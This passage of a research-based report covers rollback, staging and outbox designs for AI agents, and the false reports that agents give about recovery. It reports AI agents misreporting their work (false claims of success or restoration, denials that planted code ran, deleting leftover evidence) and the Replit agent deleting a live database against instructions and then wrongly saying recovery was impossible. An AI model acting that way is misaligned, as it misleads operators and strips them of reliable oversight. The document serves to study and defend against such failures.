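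Software by Waghmare and Sufi sorts tool calls into five classes by reversibility and, by default, prompts the user to approve any call in the three least reversible. When they replayed 1,209 harmless benchmark runs, one version would have prompted the user 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A list of irreversible actions shown only at rollback would interrupt users less, but it would come too late to prevent those actions.

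*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes another system, Planarian, which records a compensating action for each remote change and runs these actions during a rollback. This works only if a suitable compensating action exists and succeeds.

### How a false "restored" arises

Suppose the operator rolls back the billing agent's machine and asks the agent whether everything is back to normal. The agent compares the files with the 10:00 version, finds no differences and replies that it has restored the system, but it has checked only the state it can see. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a similar error by an agent called Ash, which claimed to have deleted a secret by resetting an email account, although the data was still directly recoverable.

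The operator might instead ask the agent what it did after 10:00. The rollback has removed those actions from the conversation, so the agent could answer "nothing". Google says that in ADK, the model "effectively forgets" the undone requests. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that partly avoids this by keeping a memory of earlier attempts when it restores the agent's context and environment.

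Keeping the whole conversation can cause the opposite mistake. Anthropic's software kit rewinds files but not the conversation, so the agent may report that its edits are in place after the rewind has removed them.

An agent may also assume that a command worked because it returned no error. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, using websites they ran. In some tests, the site returned a success message but changed nothing on the server. The six main agents failed 70% of these runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the false message and finished without checking the order's status. An agent trying to undo its earlier actions could make the same mistake with a refund or a request to revoke a key.

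When an agent falsely reports success, it is often hard to tell whether it misjudged the situation or reported success just to end the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of simulated robots, found false success reports from agents that had made no progress, and its tests could not distinguish between the two explanations.

Training may contribute to inaccurate reports. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two attempts at a task in which a tool refused to deliver some audio clips. One agent admitted the failure, while the other claimed it had delivered them. Both later delivered the clips another way and received full reward, because the grading program checked only the final state. Training with this reward does not favor accurate reports of failure over false ones.

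### How often agents claim success falsely

No study appears to have measured how often agents falsely report that a recovery is complete. The closest evidence comes from studies of ordinary tasks, where researchers compared the agent's claim with the actual state of the system.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analyzed 9,876 customer service runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers and databases. The agents failed 1,730 of them. Advani used the wording of each final message to separate false claims of success from admissions of failure, and a hand check of 200 messages agreed with 91.5% of their labels. In 616 runs (36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs), the agent claimed to have completed an action that it hadn't.

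The share of failures that ended in a false claim was 13% for GPT-5.2, about 30–35% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model often explained why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

False claims made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result. This suggests that independent checks reduce false claims, although Advani cautions that telecom was the only domain with such a check and differed from the others in other ways.

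Yin and colleagues deliberately made the work harder. Their agents attempted 519 tasks, first on normal websites and then on versions with complications such as network errors or misleading messages. A competent user could detect and work around every complication. The researchers judged success from the server's data. The table covers the altered websites:

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs declared finished that had failed |
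|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.2% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.1% | 58% |

Declaring a run finished isn't always an explicit claim of success. Agents also have fewer problems on ordinary websites, but recovery probably resembles the altered websites more, since something has already gone wrong. On a smaller set of the same tasks, people's first-attempt success rate fell by only 10 percentage points on the altered websites, compared with 18 to 28 points for the agents on the full set. All six models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

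Coding agents make similar errors. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a branch in the main repository, and the pull request it was supposed to update followed a branch in a fork, so the pull request wasn't updated. Of the claims the study found unfaithful, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

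Reports can also mislead by omission. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) put the same questions about a task's state to a model that saw only the agent's reports and to one that saw the full record of the run. Across 37 tasks, the reports supplied 40.7 percentage points less of the answer than the full record did.

An agent's final report can omit exactly what an operator needs to know. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers planted code that ran in 62 trials. The agents mentioned the problem in only 13 of their final reports, and three of those falsely denied that the code had run. Independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs in those three trials. In another trial, an agent deleted the file the code had left behind, so the final workspace looked clean.

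Asking a second model to read the transcript doesn't reliably catch false successes. Advani tested five models as judges. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge would rate the false one as more suspicious about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving judges the full task description didn't help, because they tended to trust confident language. A simple program that looked at word patterns reached about 83%. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of the runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its warnings were false alarms. The program is useful for choosing which runs to check, but someone still has to check them against the database.

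### The Replit database that could be restored

An agent can also report that recovery is impossible when it isn't. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin had told it not to make any changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

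The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. In a July 19 post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, then added that the rollback had worked. The agent had also contradicted its own product's documentation, which says that a rollback includes "any database changes", according to a passage quoted by the technology news site The Stack. Analytics India Magazine nevertheless reported as fact that nobody could reverse the deletion.

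A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" the answer. The spokesperson said the company had since made the agent search the documentation when asked about restoring data. Replit also separated development databases from live ones. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, they would have challenged the agent's account.

A company that believes an agent's false report that recovery is impossible might pay a ransom, apologize to customers for a permanent loss or spend days rebuilding records that still exist. PocketOS's customers rebuilt bookings by hand while the hosting company still had a copy, although no agent had told them the data was gone.

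Agents also fail to recognize ordinary successes. In *Done, But Not Sure*, the model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but did not report success in 201 of them. An operator should therefore check a claim of failure as carefully as a claim of success. For a database, the operator should read the provider's documentation, ask its support staff and try the restore on a separate copy before giving up.

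### Whether an undo button encourages risk

People sometimes take more risks when they feel protected, which safety engineers call risk compensation. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, suggest that easy recovery could have this effect on developers. Users find it annoying to approve every action, and they soon approve requests without reading them. If mistakes seem easy to undo, a developer may let the agent act on weaker evidence of what the user wants. The developer gets a smoother product, but some of the harm from the agent's mistakes falls on other people.

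Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in working agent systems. They note that researchers still dispute how strong risk compensation is for seat belts and other safety devices, where the idea has a much longer history.

No experiment appears to have directly tested whether people give agents more freedom when told that an undo exists. The nearest evidence comes from *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using a general-purpose agent. In one task, the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. In another, it identified an important file, which they could check before using. The students trusted the agent significantly less in the email task and wanted more control over it, even though that task had lower stakes. All 20 complained that the agent had sent the email without asking.

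This fits the idea that people are more careful about actions they can't undo. But the tasks also differed in whether another person saw the result and whether the student could check it first. The researchers didn't test students with and without an undo button, so the study can't show that having one would have made them careless.

The evidence on agents is no better, so the claim that snapshots create false confidence remains a plausible inference. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) comes close to testing it. Some agents got a rollback tool and a prompt describing it as "usually cheaper than patching a bad trajectory", while the comparison agents were not told about it. But the researchers designed the experiment to test recovery rather than risk-taking. A direct test would give agents identical tasks and tools, tell only half of them that an undo existed, and count the irreversible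 actions each group took.

### When a partial rollback still reduces harm

Even if rollback encourages some carelessness, it may still reduce the total harm. Suppose $p$ is the number of mistakes an agent makes each month without rollback, and $q$ is the number with it. Let $I$ be the average harm a mistake does inside the recovery boundary, $E$ the harm it does outside, and $r$ the share of the inside harm that rollback removes. Rollback then reduces total harm if

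$$q\,\bigl(E + (1-r)\,I\bigr) < p\,(E + I)$$

If a typical mistake does $100 of damage inside the boundary and $50 outside, and rollback removes 90% of the inside damage, the cost of a mistake falls from $150 to $60. The agent could then make two and a half times as many mistakes before total harm exceeded its original level.

But the external harm is $qE$, so it rises with every extra mistake. If mistakes doubled in this example, total harm would fall by 20%, but harm outside the boundary would double. The company would save money, but its customers and suppliers would be worse off. Rollback is therefore a stronger reason to relax the rules for editing files than for sending emails or payments.

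Supporters of rollback generally accept this limit. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before every destructive action, as a backstop for harmful actions that other safeguards miss. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems. Bhatia and Neuman call recovery mechanisms "absolutely necessary", although they worry about carelessness. They would keep a permanent record of each rollback and lower the reputation score of the agent that caused it, so that a successful undo doesn't hide a recurring problem.

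Saved copies work well for the state they cover. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), researchers changed an agent and then tried to change it back. A saved copy restored its original behavior, but an undo that another model wrote without seeing the old instructions did not. Neither method could undo what the changed agent had already done to users.

A rollback can also erase other people's later work, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's SQLite test and in another of their tests, which restored a file from a snapshot. Merging the file versions instead kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping changes for a person to resolve. After a plain restore, software could accurately report "file restored" even though the restore had erased someone's work.

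Researchers have little data for estimating $r$. Of the 435 works in the June 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 27 had a rollback mechanism. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's state became corrupted, or what resources it took.

The number 27 is approximate. Two people independently labeled a sample of the works, and they agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as involving rollback. The count also combines restoring an agent's own state, compensating for a half-finished job and, least often, undoing outside effects such as payments. The researchers had searched specifically for work on rollback, so the shortage probably isn't due to where they looked. Sah and colleagues have since measured recovery from one kind of failure, lost replies.

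### What a truthful recovery report would list

Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a deposit on a rental apartment. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID, so a security monitor stops the job. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit and sees only a generic error message. Bhatia and Neuman propose a short summary of what the agent completed, what the system undid, what is still pending and what is irreversible. Ideally the user would see it before the job stopped, while they could still choose which loss to accept.

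A recovery report needs the same four items. It should also list unknown outcomes and anything that nobody has checked, because readers may otherwise assume that whatever is missing from the report is fine. For the billing agent, a report at the end of the day might look like this:

| Status | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completed and left in place | The $500 invoice payment | Card processor's record, now entered in the company's books |
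| Undone | Edits to the billing files | Comparison with the 10:00 snapshot |
| Pending | Correction to 1,200 customers | Mailing service shows 900 accepted and 300 waiting |
| Irreversible | Eight strangers downloaded the customer list | File service's access log |
| Unknown | An $80 refund | Request in the tool-call log; no result from the payment service |
| Not checked | Copies of the leaked key in build logs | None yet; an engineer will search them tomorrow |

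Each line should also give the time of the check and the person responsible for the next step. A refund that was missing at 10:26 may have appeared by 10:44, and the number of customers still waiting for the correction will keep changing.

The agent can draft the explanations, but the statuses should come from records it can't edit. *Bounded Loops* (2026) applies this principle to ordinary tasks by using a separate check, not the agent's report, to determine when a job is complete. The check can be wrong, so its developer has to measure how often it accepts unfinished work. For the billing agent, the software could mark the correction as complete only when the mailing service's log accounts for all 1,200 customers.

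## Can external effects be held back until they are safe to release?

The billing agent's external actions took effect as soon as it called each tool, so the company could only deal with the results. Staging holds an external effect in a queue until someone checks the work that produced it. If the work is wrong, the software deletes the queued effect, and the company has nothing to refund, correct or report.

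### How staging works

Staging software sits between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent asks to do something outside its own machine, such as send an email.
2. The software writes the request to a queue, called an outbox, and tells the agent that the email is waiting there.
3. The agent finishes the rest of the task. Its file edits go into a private copy of the project, which nobody else uses yet.
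4. A program, a person or both check the edits and the queued requests together.
5. If the task passes, the software applies the edits and sends the requests. If it fails, the software deletes both.

Suppose the company had staged everything the billing agent did, and an employee checked the outbox at 10:10:

| Queued at | Effect | What the check finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:03 | Push of a commit | The commit contains a working key | Drop |
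| 10:05 | $500 payment | It matches an unpaid invoice | Release |
| 10:07 | 1,200 emails | Customers don't owe the late fee | Drop |
| 10:08 | Public link to a spreadsheet | The file contains personal data, and the task didn't require sharing it | Drop |

Three of the four effects would never have been released, so the company wouldn't need to replace the key, write to 1,200 customers or assess a data breach. If the operator also wants to roll the agent back to 10:00, the employee should drop the payment too, because the restored agent will propose it again.

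Which effects get released depends on the check. A program that searched only for leaked keys would have stopped the push and released the emails. But a separate check might catch errors that agents overlook. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, evidence contradicting the agent's error appeared before the failure in 72% of 95 failed runs, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures are only a rough guide to billing work, because an AI model labeled the runs and most of the runs involved answering questions rather than using outside services.

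Ordinary business software already uses a simpler form of staging. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) identifies the "transactional outbox" as the closest equivalent in production. To record an order and announce it, a program writes both the order and the announcement to its database in one transaction. A separate program then sends the announcement. A crash can't leave the order without its announcement, but it can make the second program send the announcement twice, so staging still needs idempotency keys.

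### From undoing actions to holding them back

*GoEX* (2024), an earlier design for running agents' actions, lets the agent act first, then has the user verify the result and undo it if necessary. For actions that are hard to undo, the design adds damage confinement, which limits in advance how much harm an action can do.

Two systems from 2026, Cordon and Atomix, keep undo for changes they can reverse and hold back effects they can't.

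### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that software has to check a whole task because each step can look reasonable by itself. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and posts the summary to a team chat. Reading logs and notifying the team are both normal, but together they put information from the key into a message.

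Cordon therefore treats the whole delegated task as one transaction, even if it takes many model calls and retries. It records which earlier results each result came from, so it can trace the chat message back to the logs even if the summary reworded the secret. File changes go to a private copy, and outgoing requests go to an outbox. Each outbox entry includes the destination, the content's origin, any approval it needs and an idempotency key.

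Let $T$ be the transaction, $E$ its external effects, and $W$ and $D$ the files it writes and deletes. $C_t$ stands for the constraints at the time of the check: what the user wants, what the agent may do and what company policy allows. Cordon's rule is

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D)$$

The task can take effect only if it satisfies the constraints in force at that moment, all its external effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo the file changes. A manager who withdraws a permission at 10:09 can therefore stop an email that the agent queued at 10:07.

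The researchers tested this on 45 risky workflows, such as sending out a secret or deleting many files. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Versions of existing defenses, such as output filters and sandboxes, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterward. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers designed the workflows and the versions of the other defenses, and chose risks that a whole-task check should reveal, so the result doesn't show that Cordon would detect an error such as a miscalculated late fee.

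Cordon didn't seem to interfere with ordinary work. On parts of two standard benchmarks, the agent completed 90% and 100% of tasks with Cordon, and 87.5% and 100% without it.

How much time Cordon added depended mostly on approvals. When a reviewer approved every risky action, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55, an increase of 22.7%. When the reviewer rejected them, tasks were 7.5% faster than normal because they ended early. Excluding the wait for approval, Cordon's runs were about a quarter shorter than unprotected ones, so the wait must have averaged around 12 seconds. In practice, an employee who is in a meeting could take an hour to respond.

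### Atomix

Atomix uses smaller transactions. A developer groups the actions that must succeed or fail together, usually one phase of an agent's work rather than a whole job. Atomix then treats each action according to its type:

| Type of effect | Example | During the transaction | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | Happens immediately | Stays in place | Atomix cancels it |
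| Bufferable | Local file write | Waits | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email | Waits | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

With Atomix, an agent planning a trip can get real confirmation numbers for a hotel and a car while its email to the traveler is held back. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations and deletes the unsent email. The hotel still receives a booking and then a cancellation, and may charge a cancellation fee.

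Once every tool call has returned, the surrounding software "seals" the transaction, and the agent can't add anything to it. Atomix then checks whether earlier work on the same records has finished. It gives each transaction $T$ a position $e(T)$ in a common order and keeps a counter, $\text{frontier}(r)$, for each resource $r$. The counter reaches a given position only when all earlier transactions on that resource have finished. $T$ can take effect only if

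$$\text{frontier}(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every resource } r \text{ that } T \text{ read or changed}$$

For example, one agent may be canceling an order while another prepares an email confirming its delivery. Atomix holds the email until the cancellation has finished. It then detects that the order has changed since the second agent read it, so it drops the email and has that agent try again.

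Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether emails went out when they shouldn't have. They ran 100 trials for each of five reasons to abandon a transaction, such as a failed tool or a timeout:

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating after the failure | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool labeled incorrectly | 300 |

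Every method also delivered all 500 intended emails. Two other methods that hold back irreversible actions sent no unwanted emails either, after the researchers wrote extra code for the email tool. Holding the email back seems to matter more than which system does it, though Atomix needed less code per tool.

Atomix helped less with finishing tasks. When each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, an agent with Atomix completed 17 of 30 retail tasks without leaving errors behind. With checkpoint restore and replay, the agent completed 16.

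The software itself added only 7.7 microseconds per step. The delay users notice comes from waiting for the transaction to finish. An agent that hangs can delay later work on the same records until it times out.

Atomix doesn't check whether an action makes sense. The researchers submitted 22 transactions that broke a task's rules, and Atomix carried out all of them. It carried out none after the researchers added a program to check the transactions' content. None of the billing agent's tool calls failed, so Atomix without such a check would probably have released the late-fee emails.

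### When a rollback conflicts with later work

Even with staging, an operator may discover a mistake after some effects have been released. Rolling back only the faulty part of a job is quicker than starting over, but later steps may depend on that part.

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds possible meeting times and sends invitations for one of them. The calendars it used later turn out to be outdated. The software can easily restore and repeat the search, but the invitations have already been sent, and the new results may not include the time they propose.

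DART allows a partial rollback only from a point that meets four conditions: the software can identify exactly which part of the job failed, that part had reached a complete result at that point, repeating it won't reopen unrelated work, and its effects permit a rollback. DART also rules out a partial rollback if a later step has already used the faulty part's output and taken effect, as the invitations have. It then reruns the whole task.

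In one scheduling test, a restore procedure that the researchers built on LangGraph failed every time. DART succeeded after repeating one action, and a full rerun succeeded after repeating about 25. Across 47 recovery decisions, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, and the researchers' audit found no mistakes in either group. The audit used rules they had written for each task and had no independent reviewers.

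Yang and colleagues describe a full rerun as always safe. That claim seems too strong for tasks with external effects, because rerunning the meeting task would send a second set of invitations unless something detected the repeat.

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general check. In the paper's example, a school approves the purchase of one laptop, and an agent authorizes payment to supplier R. The agent then restores a checkpoint from before the approval to compare supplier L. If it relies only on its restored files, it could ask for a second approval or pay both suppliers.

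Their software keeps a log of authorizations that a restore doesn't delete. Before it allows a restore, fork or merge, it lists every way the task could still finish within the rules. It then removes any sequence of actions that could leave a required outcome impossible, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. The agent may follow any sequence that remains. If none do, the software rejects the request and gives a proof that there is no safe way to continue.

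The repeated removal matters because two plans can each be safe but impossible to support together. Zheng and colleagues consider a software release that must allow for two plans:

- In a normal release, the team gets approval and then deploys.
- In an emergency, it deploys first and then files a report.

The agent is forbidden to get approval after deploying, so if it deploys first, it can no longer complete a normal release. The software therefore removes the emergency sequence, which deploys first. But the emergency plan was also required and can no longer finish, so the software removes the normal sequence too and rejects the request.

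An acceptance expires if another tool call takes effect before the restore does, and the software then has to check again. Zheng and colleagues proved the core of the method correct in the proof checker Lean and ran 19 tests on the software. The method requires a complete list of the tool calls a task could make, showing which calls refer to the same action. A company could write such a list for paying an invoice, but it would be hard to write one for an open-ended research job.

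### Keeping the record outside the rollback

All of this fails if a restore erases the record of which effects have already been released. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) keeps this record separate from the state it restores, like the effect log proposed in *ACRFence*. Before calling an outside service, the software saves a record of what it is about to do and reserves any single-use approval. After the call, it marks the result as committed, failed or unknown.

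Restoring a checkpoint leaves these records in place, so the billing company would still have one for the 10:05 payment. A restore also can't bring back a permission that somebody has since revoked.

If a crash leaves a call's outcome unknown, Agent libOS never repeats the call automatically. It can request a receipt from the service if the developer has set this up. Otherwise, the outcome stays unknown until a person resolves it. Zhang states that the system doesn't undo irreversible effects.

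By default, Agent libOS stores its records in a local database, so a company that restores snapshots of the whole machine should keep the database somewhere else.

### What staging cannot hold back

Some tasks can't continue until an external effect is released. A negotiating agent has to send its offer, and a developer's agent may need to push code to see whether the build server's tests pass. The company using the negotiating agent can still check the offer and release it separately, then hold the purchase order and payment that follow for review.

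An outbox also can't release several irreversible effects as a single action. Atomix sends them one after another, and if one keeps failing, it stops and records which effects went out. A developer can reduce the risk of a partial release by putting the action most likely to fail first. For example, the agent should buy a non-refundable ticket before it emails the traveler that the trip is booked.

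Staging depends on correct labels. If a developer labels file sharing as reversible, Atomix will share the spreadsheet before the check. Many published tools don't describe their effects, so the company would have to label those itself. It is safer to hold back the effects of any unlabeled tool.

A queued effect can also become outdated. Suppose the agent queues the $500 payment at 10:05, an employee pays the same invoice by hand at 10:30, and a manager approves the outbox at 11:00. The supplier gets paid twice, even though the payment was correct when the agent proposed it. Atomix would detect the conflict only if the employee's payment had also gone through Atomix. The software that releases the payment should therefore check the invoice again just before releasing it.

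Staging covers only actions that go through it. An agent with unrestricted command-line and internet access could send an email without using the staged email tool. Cordon blocks network access for commands by default, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantees don't cover tools whose effects it can't observe.

### Simpler ways to hold effects back

Most companies don't need a full transaction system to get some of these benefits:

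| Measure | In the billing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | The agent writes the emails, and an employee sends them | Somebody has to read them, and many services have no drafts |
| Sending delay | With a ten-minute delay, the operator could cancel the emails until 10:17 | It helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time |
| Spending limit | A daily limit of $600 allows the invoice payment but blocks a duplicate | It allows a mistaken payment below the limit |
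| Approval of each irreversible action | An employee can refuse the public link | People may approve requests without reading them |

A sending delay is less useful than it looks because it can also delay the discovery of a problem. The operator noticed the problem at 10:10 because the emails had gone out. If the emails had still been waiting, the operator might not have noticed until 10:17. A delay works better if the software also sends somebody a sample of the held messages.

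A reviewer who approves actions one by one sees each action without the others, which is the weakness Chen and colleagues describe. Reviewing the whole outbox once, at the end of the task, gives the reviewer more context and interrupts them less. For a company with one billing agent, an outbox that an employee reviews twice a day may be enough. Cordon and Atomix make more sense when many agents work on the same records, or when there are too many actions for people to review.

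Whether to hold back a particular effect depends on what a mistake would cost after every remedy. Let $p$ be the chance that the effect is wrong, $d$ the chance that the check would catch it, $H$ the harm that refunds and corrections couldn't repair, and $K$ the cost of the delay and the check. Holding the effect back is worthwhile if

$$p \, d \, H > K$$

Suppose 2% of the agent's actions are wrong and the check catches half of those. If a false mass email would do $6,000 of lasting harm, holding each mass email for the check saves $60 on average, well over the cost of a few minutes of an employee's time. A mistaken $500 card payment to a regular supplier might leave only about $15 in lost fees once the supplier refunds it. Holding each such payment saves 15 cents on average, so the company should probably let the agent pay and rely on a spending limit.
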